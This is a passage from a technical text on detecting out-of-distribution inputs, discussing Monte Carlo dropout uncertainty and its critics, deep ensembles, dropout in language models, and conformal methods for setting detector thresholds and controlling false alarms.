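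This happened only with ReLU units. The spread kept growing with distance from the data in the ReLU networks, but stayed bounded in networks with tanh units, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. It was so much smaller with tanh that the published plot magnifies it. The formula for a single hidden layer suggests why. If unit $j$ has output $h_j(x)$ and outgoing weight $w_j$, the variance across masks is

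$$
r(1-r)\sum_j w_j^2\,h_j(x)^2
$$

In the earlier example, the contributions of 2 and 1 give a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the units are ReLUs without biases and the input becomes ten times as large, the contributions grow to 20 and 10 and the standard deviation to about 11.2. With tanh units, no contribution can exceed the size of its weight, so the standard deviation is bounded. The activation function therefore partly determines whether a distant input gets a high uncertainty score.

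The dropout rate mattered less in this experiment. Tanh networks with 10% dropout started training with a smaller spread than those with 20%, but the difference had almost vanished by the end.

Monte Carlo dropout handled gaps within the data less well. Gal and Ghahramani removed several stretches from a record of solar irradiance and used a ReLU network to fill them in. The spread of its predictions increased in the gaps, but by too little, and *Uncertainty Quality*, a thesis chapter that repeats the experiment, calls the underestimate considerable. Variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty because their objective penalises $q$ heavily for including weights that the posterior rules out, but only lightly for leaving out weights that the posterior allows.

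A spread that is too small everywhere need not harm a detector, because only the ranking matters. A larger problem is that the scale of the spread varies between models and datasets. In an example from Gal and Ghahramani, a test input's standard deviation of 5 is high if nearly all familiar inputs have values between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have values between 10 and 15. They recommend comparing each input with the distribution of values on familiar data, which is also how a detector would set its threshold.

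Their most extensive test used ten regression datasets, with tasks such as predicting house prices and concrete strength. They measured predictive log-likelihood, which penalises a model for being confidently wrong or needlessly unsure. Dropout did better than two other approximate Bayesian methods on all ten datasets. However, the test examples came from random splits of the same datasets, so the result only covers uncertainty on inputs similar to the training data.

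The rotated digit and carbon dioxide experiments both showed that the spread can increase on unfamiliar inputs. However, the first used a single example, and the second compared curves by eye. Gal and Ghahramani did not report a detection rate, false-alarm rate or AUROC for a set of outliers in any of these experiments.

### How many passes, and at what cost

With too few passes, the sampled outputs may not vary, even when the model is uncertain. For input B, each pass gives "dog" or "cat" with equal probability. Two passes agree half the time, in which case the estimated mutual information is 0. Five passes all agree about 6% of the time, and ten about 0.2%. Rarer disagreement takes more passes to detect. If each pass has a one-in-ten chance of giving a different answer, ten passes all agree 35% of the time and thirty passes about 4%.

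Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their carbon dioxide plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Averaging over passes can also improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the test error of one convolutional network from 7.95% with rescaled weights to 7.71% with 100 passes, and 20 passes were enough for a clear improvement. Averaging did not improve accuracy on ImageNet.

Later studies mostly settle on 10 to 25 passes. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which labels images pixel by pixel, gives both quality and running time:

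| Passes | AUROC of the uncertainty estimate | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.1% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 83.6% | 0.47 |
| 20 | 83.2% | 0.93 |
| 30 | 83.8% | 1.42 |

The time grows in proportion to the number of passes, but the quality hardly changes after ten. In the same comparison, predicting from several altered copies of the image did better than any of these settings, with 88.1% in 0.86 seconds. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) also found little benefit beyond 10 passes, and *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025), which estimates the relative positions of sensors, chose 25. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes but found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

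A designer can choose the number of passes without using outliers. For a model that diagnoses brain tumours, *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) tried 10 to 100 passes and looked for the point where the average uncertainty stopped changing much. This is a sensible minimum, but an average over many scans can settle while the scores of individual scans still fluctuate. An input near the threshold may then be accepted on one run and rejected on the next. Using the same dropout masks for every input makes the decision repeatable, although it still depends on which masks the designer drew.

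Training takes no more computation than for any other network with dropout. At test time, ten full passes take about ten times the arithmetic of the softmax score, or roughly three times that of ODIN. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel if many copies of the input are put into one batch. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) still lists slow inference as a drawback, particularly for large models, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Monte Carlo dropout often needs more passes than Bayesian methods that take more computation to train.

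Monte Carlo dropout needs much less computation if the network uses dropout only near the output. The earlier layers then give the same result every time, so the detector can run them once and repeat only the rest. In the LeNet experiment, 100 passes would need one run through the convolutional layers. But the spread then reflects uncertainty about only the last layer's weights, so if the earlier layers turn an outlier into the features of an ordinary digit, more passes will not help detect it.

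## Whether dropout uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs

Running more passes gives a more precise estimate of the spread of a dropout network's predictions, but this helps a detector only if the spread is larger on unfamiliar inputs. Gal and Ghahramani argued that the spread approximates epistemic uncertainty, which should be low where training data are plentiful and high where they are missing. Several groups have since disputed this argument with proofs and experiments.

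### Duplicated data

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn by trial and error and must identify actions they haven't tried enough. They prove that duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises the average loss per example plus a penalty on the weights. Duplication doesn't change the average, so the same weights minimise the total. Under exact Bayesian inference, the copies would count as new evidence and reduce the uncertainty.

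Osband and colleagues call this lemma "somewhat contrived", but they find the same problem without exact copies. Suppose a network estimates a single number by adding up the weights of $d$ units, each of which stays on with probability $r$. The best solution gives every unit the same weight $\theta$, so the prediction has mean $dr\theta$ and standard deviation $\theta\sqrt{dr(1-r)}$. Their ratio is

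$$
\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{dr}}
$$

With 100 units and $r=0.5$, the ratio of the spread to the average is 0.1. If the measurements average 10, the spread is about 1, whether there are ten measurements or ten million. If each measurement has noise of standard deviation 1, the uncertainty about the average should fall from about 0.3 with ten measurements to 0.0003 with ten million. An agent that uses dropout to choose between two slot machines also never completely stops picking the worse one, because the masks always have some chance of switching off every unit that favours the better one.

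The lemma keeps the weight penalty fixed, and the usual objection is that the Bayesian derivation does not allow this. In that derivation the weight decay is $\lambda=rl^2/(2\beta N)$, so doubling the number of examples $N$ should halve it. The objection is correct, but it doesn't fix the problem in the example above, because the ratio there does not depend on $\lambda$. Lower weight decay lets $\theta$ grow a little, so following the formula slightly increases the spread as data accumulate.

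The dropout rate therefore has to change as well. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, acknowledge that a fixed rate is a weakness. The network can then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to fit the data. They let training choose the rate, using the loss

$$
-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\hat\omega_n)+\frac1N\sum_{\text{layers}}\left(\frac{rl^2}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2-K\,H(r)\right)
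$$

Here $K$ is the number of units feeding into a layer and $H(r)=-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)$. The entropy $H(r)$ is largest at $r=0.5$, so it pushes the share of dropped units towards one half, while the first term pushes it towards zero because random masks make the fit worse. As $N$ grows, the entropy term has less effect and the share of dropped units falls towards zero.

A mask value is either 0 or 1, so the loss has no usable gradient with respect to $r$. Gal and colleagues replace the hard switch with a smooth one. For a drop probability $q=1-r$ and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, the switch is

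$$
\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac1t\Bigl(\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Bigr)\right)
$$

and the unit's output is multiplied by $1-\tilde z$. With $q=0.1$ and $t=0.1$, a draw of $u=0.5$ gives a value of practically 0 and keeps the unit, while $u=0.95$ gives about 0.999 and drops it. Most draws land close to 0 or 1, but $\tilde z$ changes smoothly with $q$, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the rate.

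Gal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on noisy points from a straight line. With 10 training points the learned drop rate was near 0.5 in every layer, and with 10,000 it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that in linear regression the best drop rate approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit, provided every input feature varies. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the drop rate improves the approximation, but point out that it guarantees neither how fast the uncertainty shrinks nor how close it comes to the exact answer. The thesis chapter also reports a case where a drop rate of 0.5 scored better on the training objective, although the network predicted test data better with no dropout.

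This objection matters less for outlier detection than for exploration, because a detector only uses one trained network to rank inputs. Learning the dropout rate doesn't help much with ranking, since each layer uses the same rate for every input.

The lemma also applies only to duplicating a whole dataset. Duplicating only some examples does change the training objective, so the lemma leaves open whether the spread is lower in well-covered regions than in sparse ones.

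### The gap between two clusters

A detector has a more direct problem if the spread stays low where data are missing. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that this must happen between clusters of data in a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, if dropout applies to the hidden units but not to the inputs. Because the masks are independent, the variance is the sum over units given earlier for a single hidden layer. With $a_j(x)$ as the weighted input to ReLU unit $j$, including its constant, it is

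$$
\mathrm{Var}\,f(x)=r(1-r)\sum_j w_j^2\max\bigl(0,a_j(x)\bigr)^2
$$

Each squared term is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises quadratically on the other, so it is convex. Their sum is also convex, so the variance at any point on a straight line between two inputs can't exceed the larger of its values at those inputs.

Suppose the familiar inputs cluster around −1 and 1, and the network has two hidden units, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, each with an outgoing weight of 1. With $r=0.5$ the variance is $x^2/4$.

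| Input | Variance |
|---|---|
| −1 (familiar) | 0.25 |
| 0 (in the gap) | 0 |
| 1 (familiar) | 0.25 |
| 3 (beyond the data) | 2.25 |

A threshold that accepts both clusters rejects the input 3 but accepts 0, which has the lowest uncertainty. Other weights would change the uncertainty values, but none could produce a peak in the gap between the clusters. Such a detector always accepts a single convex region of inputs, whereas a one-class SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel can draw a separate boundary around each cluster.

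A convex variance can be correct, as it is in exact Bayesian linear regression. Foong and colleagues therefore compared dropout with two close approximations to the exact answer for a network with 50 hidden units: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weights slowly but accurately, and the Gaussian process that the network becomes when its hidden layer is infinitely wide. On two clusters of points in a plane, both approximations showed much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them, while dropout's uncertainty was no higher between them.

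A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that a network with two hidden ReLU layers can match any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance on a bounded region as closely as desired, at any dropout rate between 0 and 1. In the example, a unit in the second layer could compute $\max(0,1-|x|)$ from the first layer's outputs. This unit is 1 in the middle of the gap and 0 at both clusters, so randomly dropping it makes predictions vary only in the gap. The first layer needs many units that each contribute a little, so that dropping some of them has little effect. The theorem fails if the network also drops inputs. Such a network, however deep, can't have low variance at two inputs where its average predictions differ a lot.

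The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Foong and colleagues trained deeper networks on the same two clusters and compared dropout's standard deviation with the Gaussian process's at 300 points along the line between the clusters. Dropout's was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's in the gap and somewhat too large at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When they started from weights that already gave high uncertainty in the gap, training removed it, so the training objective is at least partly the cause of the low uncertainty there.

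In an image with thousands of pixel values, a real outlier seldom falls in such a gap, on a line between training images, so the theorem itself applies mostly to data with few dimensions. Foong and colleagues tested for a related problem on a ship-engine dataset with 14 inputs. They gave each model five labelled examples and let it request 50 more, each time the one whose prediction had the highest variance. The table gives the error on test data. Always predicting the average would have an error of about 1.

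| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, own choice | Gaussian process, random choice | Dropout, own choice | Dropout, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The Gaussian process learned far more from examples it selected than from random ones. With one hidden layer, dropout did three times worse than random selection, and with more layers its selections made little difference. Dropout kept selecting examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall. This is close to what we would expect from Osband and colleagues' lemma, even though no one had duplicated the data here.

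Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found a similar fault in networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 points from a curve with a gap in the middle. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process and of a more exactly sampled Bayesian neural network rose in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's uncertainty stayed nearly constant throughout. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors in the hole in its training data, but the spread of its predictions did not increase there.

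This differs from Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, in which the spread of the ReLU networks' predictions kept growing beyond the data. Those networks were much larger and predicted much further ahead. The thesis chapter recommends large networks because they can fit the same data in more ways, so their predictions tend to vary more elsewhere. Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before the method is rejected outright. Still, a designer can't assume that the spread will rise just outside the training data, where near outliers are likely to be.

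### Zero probability for the true model

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of dropout's distribution over weights. If training ends with two weights of 2 and 1, the masks can produce only (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the true weights are 1.9 and 1.1, dropout gives them zero probability. They demonstrate this with a curve built from ten bumps of different heights, where dropout allows 1,024 combinations and none is the true one. The allowed combinations also lie far apart for reasons unrelated to the data. They conclude that the method is essentially non-Bayesian.

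This test is too strict for a detector. A single network with fixed weights also fails it, as their own results show, and so does any finite collection of networks, however well their disagreement tracks unfamiliarity. The thesis chapter had already offered a partial answer. A computer can store only finitely many values for a weight, so using a prior over those values keeps the divergence between the dropout distribution and the prior finite. This improves the derivation but doesn't bring the allowed combinations any closer to the truth.

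In the same bump model, dropout can rank a well-measured place as more uncertain than an unmeasured one, because its variance grows with the size of the fitted weights. Suppose the bumps barely overlap and one has a true height of 1.5. With plenty of data near that bump, training sets its weight to about 1.5, and at $r=0.5$ the dropout variance at its centre is $0.25\times1.5^2\approx0.56$. With no data near it, only weight decay acts on the weight, which shrinks to 0, so the dropout variance is 0. With the prior variance of 1 and noise standard deviation of 0.25 that Le Folgoc and colleagues use, the exact Bayesian variance is 1 with no data and about 0.006 after ten measurements at the centre. Units in a deep network respond to much wider ranges of inputs than these bumps do, so this reversed ranking may not carry over in full.

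### Ensembles of separately trained networks

The main alternative to dropout is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017. The designer trains several networks from different random starting weights, averages their predictions and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Unlike dropout's thinned networks, which share one set of weights, the members of an ensemble can learn quite different solutions.

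When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks from several training runs, the uncertainty rose in the gap and beyond the data, much as it did for the Gaussian process. Combining networks without dropout matched the Gaussian process even more closely. In these experiments, the variation between training runs showed where data was missing, and the dropout masks added little.

Ensembles can also fail to show uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Osband and colleagues trained one on eleven points, ten with the value 0 and the last with the value 5. Every member fitted the points exactly, and the members agreed almost everywhere else as well. To make them disagree where data are missing, Osband and colleagues add a different random network to each member and never train that part. The trainable part learns to cancel it at the training points, but nothing in training makes it do so elsewhere.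 They prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, a version that also adds noise to the training data gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

Ovadia and colleagues published an early comparison of such methods on shifted data, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, in 2019. No single method performed best throughout, according to the summary in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026). How closely a method approximates exact Bayesian inference is also only an indirect measure of how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs, and Li and colleagues argue that even exact epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting them.

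An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much training as a single network, whereas dropout only adds forward passes at test time. The difference matters for large language models. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) puts the peak memory of an ensemble at about three times that of a single model and calls this prohibitive above 30 billion parameters.

### Networks trained without dropout

Many language models were trained without dropout, which is a problem for Monte Carlo dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that the older models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 dropped 10% of units in training, while the developers of LLaMA report no dropout. Large models are typically trained on each piece of text only once, so they overfit little and have less need for dropout. In tests on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues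 got better language models without it.

A network trained without dropout can still use it at test time, but the Bayesian argument no longer applies because training never adjusted the weights to work under random masks. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reports that this can compete with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout in regression if the uncertainty is suitably rescaled. Rescaling doesn't change how a detector ranks inputs, but changing the dropout rate can alter that ranking. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes choosing the rate that makes the true labels most likely, which requires labelled data but no outliers.

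*Distilling What Matters* (2026) checks whether forced dropout gives any signal in language models. With 10% dropout and three passes, the mutual information was above zero for all 500 test sequences, averaging 0.049 for GPT2-XL and 0.152 for OPT-2.7B. This shows that the passes disagree, but not that they disagree more on unfamiliar text. GPT-2 models were trained with dropout, so the GPT2-XL result is weak evidence about models trained without it.

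Random dropout masks can also make predictions less accurate. Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned 19 small language models, with 4 to 355 million parameters, to judge whether answers and continuations were correct. They ran each test item 100 times with 10% dropout. Ten of the 19 models became less accurate, and one fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is about chance on a two-way task. They averaged the accuracy of single passes instead of scoring the averaged prediction, so their results probably overstate the loss for a detector that combines its passes. But if single passes are no better than guessing, we are unlikely to learn much about the input from their disagreement.

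In larger models, researchers now mostly apply dropout to a small added part. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices with few parameters. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty methods of this type, includes a version of Monte Carlo dropout. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses Monte Carlo dropout with a 10% dropout rate and ten passes, alongside an ensemble of ten separately trained corrections. Both methods are practical because the large model stays the same.

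Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, adapt Concrete Dropout to this setting. They write the correction as $BDA$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of random zeros and ones. Each zero removes one component of the correction, and they learn a separate probability for each entry. They report better results than with plain dropout on the same components, but their goal is calibration, and a model can be well calibrated on familiar questions and still be just as confident on unfamiliar ones.

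In all these versions, the spread across passes reflects only uncertainty about the correction. The passes can therefore give similar predictions for an unfamiliar text if the frozen weights map it to familiar features, as can happen in networks that use dropout only near the output.

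## Setting the threshold for a known false-alarm rate

A working detector needs a threshold as well as a score, and AUROC doesn't supply one. The one-class SVM comes with a threshold, but ν doesn't fix the false-alarm rate on new inputs. With ν = 5%, the digit detector rejected 9% of new zeros.

To get a target false-alarm rate on new inputs, the designer holds back some in-distribution inputs from training, scores them with the finished detector, and sets the threshold at a low quantile of those scores. If there are 99 held-back inputs, called the calibration set, and the target is 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest calibration score. A new input's score falls below the threshold exactly when at most four of the 99 calibration inputs score as low or lower.

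### The conformal p-value

The same rule can be written as a statistical test. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the p-value

$$
p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}
$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the calibration inputs and a low score means unfamiliar. If four of the 99 score as low as $x$ or lower, $p(x)=5/100$, and a detector with a 5% target flags $x$. With five, $p(x)=6/100$ and the detector accepts it.

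The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If the new input is in-distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest five. Ties can only reduce this chance.

The argument holds however the detector computes the score and whatever the size of the calibration set, so it applies to ODIN, dropout variance or a detector that somebody else has already trained. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. Random scores would also give 5% false alarms, but they would miss 95% of the outliers.

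Training inputs can't serve as calibration inputs, because the detector has adapted to them and the threshold would come out too high.

The added 1 in the formula matters when the calibration set is small. With 20 calibration inputs, a designer might set the threshold at the uncorrected 5% quantile and flag any input for which at most one of the 20 looks as strange. That rule's true false-alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses an uncorrected quantile of this kind, so it treats its stated rate as approximate.

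With $n$ calibration inputs, the p-value cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. A target false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 calibration inputs, and with fewer the detector never flags anything.

### What one calibration set can promise

The 5% is an average over calibration sets. One designer's 99 inputs might happen to look unusually familiar, which would set the threshold too high and push the false-alarm rate above 5%. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that gives the exact spread. For a continuous score, the false-alarm rate of a threshold at the $k$-th lowest of $n$ calibration scores follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$.

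If the threshold is the fifth-lowest of 99 calibration scores, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The rate exceeds 8% for about one calibration set in ten. The relative spread is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs and $\alpha$ is the target rate, so lower targets need more data. Even with 1,600 calibration inputs, a 1% target can produce a true rate above 1.5%.

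Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on more than 530,000 images of house numbers. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images, aimed for a 10% false-alarm rate with each, and measured the rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates varied around 10% much as the Beta distribution predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

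A designer can set a lower threshold to limit the false-alarm rate with a chosen confidence, not just on average. With 99 inputs, 90% confidence that the rate is at most 5% requires setting the threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest. This reduces the average false-alarm rate to 2%, but the detector misses more outliers.

Bates and colleagues extend this to all thresholds at once. They find ceilings $b_1\le\dots\le b_n$ such that, with 90% probability, the false-alarm rate at the $i$-th lowest score is below $b_i$ for every $i$. They then replace the p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Because the ceilings hold simultaneously, the designer can choose the threshold after seeing the calibration scores.

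### Many inputs and few outliers

Even when the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, most alarms can be false. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers and that the detector catches 80% of them. It then raises 80 correct alarms and an expected 495 false ones, so about 86% of its alarms are false.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| In-distribution inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
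| All inputs | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are right. A person who checks every flag will usually find nothing wrong and may stop taking the alarms seriously. Frequent measurements cause the same problem even at much lower false-alarm rates. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets a 0.1% rate for industrial sensors and notes that, with a reading every ten seconds, this means a false alarm about every three hours.

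An operator may therefore prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, to a target $\alpha$. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ lowest p-values. With ten inputs and a target of 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.10. If the lowest p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure flags three inputs. Testing each input separately at 10% would flag four.

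The procedure needs a large calibration set when outliers are rare. With 99 calibration inputs, no p-value is below 0.01. For 10,000 inputs and a 10% target, the limit reaches 0.01 only at $k=1{,}000$, so the procedure would almost certainly flag nothing in the example above. It would need at least 1,249 calibration inputs to flag 80 outliers that all had the lowest possible p-value.

Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the average false discovery rate below its target with conformal p-values, even though these all depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually familiar-looking inputs, every p-value comes out too low. This dependence makes Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to judge whether a batch contains any outlier, unreliable. When the test and calibration sets are large and there are three times as many test inputs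 as calibration inputs, Fisher's test at a nominal 5% level raises a false alarm on about 20% of clean batches.

They also measured the downside of the stricter p-values. The table shows results for four of their data sets, with 10% outliers in the test data and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The score came from an isolation forest, a detector that measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the others. The "unlucky" columns give the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate over repeated splits of the data.

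| Data | Unlucky rate, ordinary p-values | Outliers found | Unlucky rate, adjusted p-values | Outliers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft sensors (Shuttle) | 22.8% | 98.1% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Mammograms | 28.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 5.9% |

The adjustment loses few detections when the detector separates the outliers well. On the digits, however, it eliminated more than three quarters of the detections in order to bring the false-alarm rate in the unlucky cases under the target.

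### Misses and drift

None of these guarantees limits how many outliers the detector misses, because the calibration set contains none. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) report FPR95 values from 32% to 91% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, depending on the detector and the outliers.

The false-alarm guarantee no longer holds if ordinary inputs change. Suppose the scores of ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the lowest 5%. If a dirty lens lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 12.6%. A drop of a full standard deviation raises it to 26%.

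A change in the mix of classes can change the overall false-alarm rate. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different classes. If the rate is 2% for dogs and 8% for cats, an even mix gives 5%, but a mix with 90% cats gives 7.4%. Setting a separate threshold for each class, so that every class has the same rate, avoids this.

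Sometimes a detector only has to be given a new threshold to work on a different kind of input. *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers in prompts to language models, found that its signal for clean prompts averaged 0.68 on news summaries and 0.83 on maths problems. The signal for triggered prompts was far below both averages, so the detector still worked, but a threshold set on one kind of prompt was wrong for the other.

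No threshold helps if a change in the inputs stops the detector from ranking new classes as more unusual than known ones. When Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on sketches of known ImageNet classes and ordinary photographs of new classes, all nine had an AUROC below 50%, so a threshold that caught most of the photographs would usually have rejected most of the sketches too.

If outliers hidden in the calibration set score lower than ordinary inputs, they lower the threshold, so the detector misses more outliers but raises no extra false alarms. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) proves this and states that it no longer holds if the outliers were also in the detector's training data.

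### Thresholds that change in deployment

One response to drift is to give more weight to the calibration inputs that most resemble current conditions. If input $i$ has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$
\alpha+\sum_i\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\,d_i
$$

where $d_i$ measures how far the new input and calibration input $i$ are from being exchangeable. Low weights on outdated inputs tighten the bound, but they also shrink the effective calibration set. If 999 inputs have a weight of 0.1 each, the smallest possible p-value is about 1% instead of 0.1%.

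The method in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) learns the weights as a signal arrives, so that the p-values stay evenly spread. With one forecasting model, this cut the average calibration error from 3.8 to 2.5 points. The method flags the start of an abnormal period and then quickly adapts to it. The researchers consider this an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms, but the method would also soon treat a machine that stays broken as normal.

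A self-adjusting threshold can also hide a change from its operator. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a question-answering system in which such a threshold kept the error rate at 10.2% after a harmful shift to computer science questions, while the rate with a fixed threshold reached 23.6%. The operator of the self-adjusting system would have seen almost nothing unusual in the error rate, so it is safer to run a separate test for change alongside the threshold. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) studies tests that in effect bet against the p-values being evenly spread. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 100 is at most 1%, so a gain that large is good evidence of drift.

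Limiting misses requires labelled outliers, which a deployed system can collect. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system that sends an expert every flagged input and a random share of the accepted ones. Suppose the expert checks one in five accepted inputs and finds 2 outliers among them, along with 90 among the flagged inputs. Those 2 represent about 10 accepted outliers, so the estimated miss rate is 10 out of 100. The system starts by flagging everything and lowers the threshold only as far as an upper confidence limit on the miss rate allows.

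This reverses the usual guarantee, since it keeps the miss rate below a chosen level while the false-alarm rate depends on the score. It is also slow when outliers are rare. The experiments on artificial data used 20% outliers, and at 1% the theoretical bound on the waiting time is at least 20 times as large.

Yamada and colleagues also retrain the score on the outliers found so far. In CIFAR-10 tests starting from the energy score, this raised the acceptance rate for familiar images by more than 40% compared with adapting the threshold alone, while misses stayed below 5%. When they replaced far outliers with near ones partway through, misses exceeded 5% until the system had adapted. Their proof assumes that the outliers do not change and covers a more cautious version of the method than the one they tested.

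### When "unsure" is the better answer

Suppose a miss costs $M$, a false alarm costs $F$ and a human check costs $c$. If an input has probability $q$ of being an outlier, answering "in" costs $qM$ on average and answering "out" costs $(1-q)F$. "Unsure", followed by a check, is cheapest when

$$
\frac{c}{M}<q<1-\frac{c}{F}
$$

With $M=100$, $F=10$ and $c=2$, "unsure" is the best answer for every $q$ between 2% and 80%. In the example with 575 flags, a flagged input has a 14% chance of being an outlier. Answering "out" costs 8.6 on average, answering "in" costs 13.9, and a check costs 2. An accepted input has a 0.2% chance of being an outlier, so "in" is the best answer. If a check cost more than about 9, "unsure" would never be the best answer.

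A third answer, "unsure", is useful only if "out" triggers something more drastic than a check, such as stopping a production line. Many systems already send every flagged input to a person, so "out" already means "unsure" there. The rule also requires $q$, which the p-value does not provide. All 575 flagged inputs had a p-value of at most 5%, yet 86% of them were ordinary.

A classifier may also need to abstain on familiar inputs, such as a blurred photograph that could show either a cat or a dog. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $c$, the best rule is to abstain when the largest class probability is at most $1-c$ (*When in Doubt, Summon the Titans*, 2021). This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, which they often are not on outliers. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) therefore combines both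 reasons for abstaining, ambiguous inputs and outliers, in one rule and lets the user set their relative importance.

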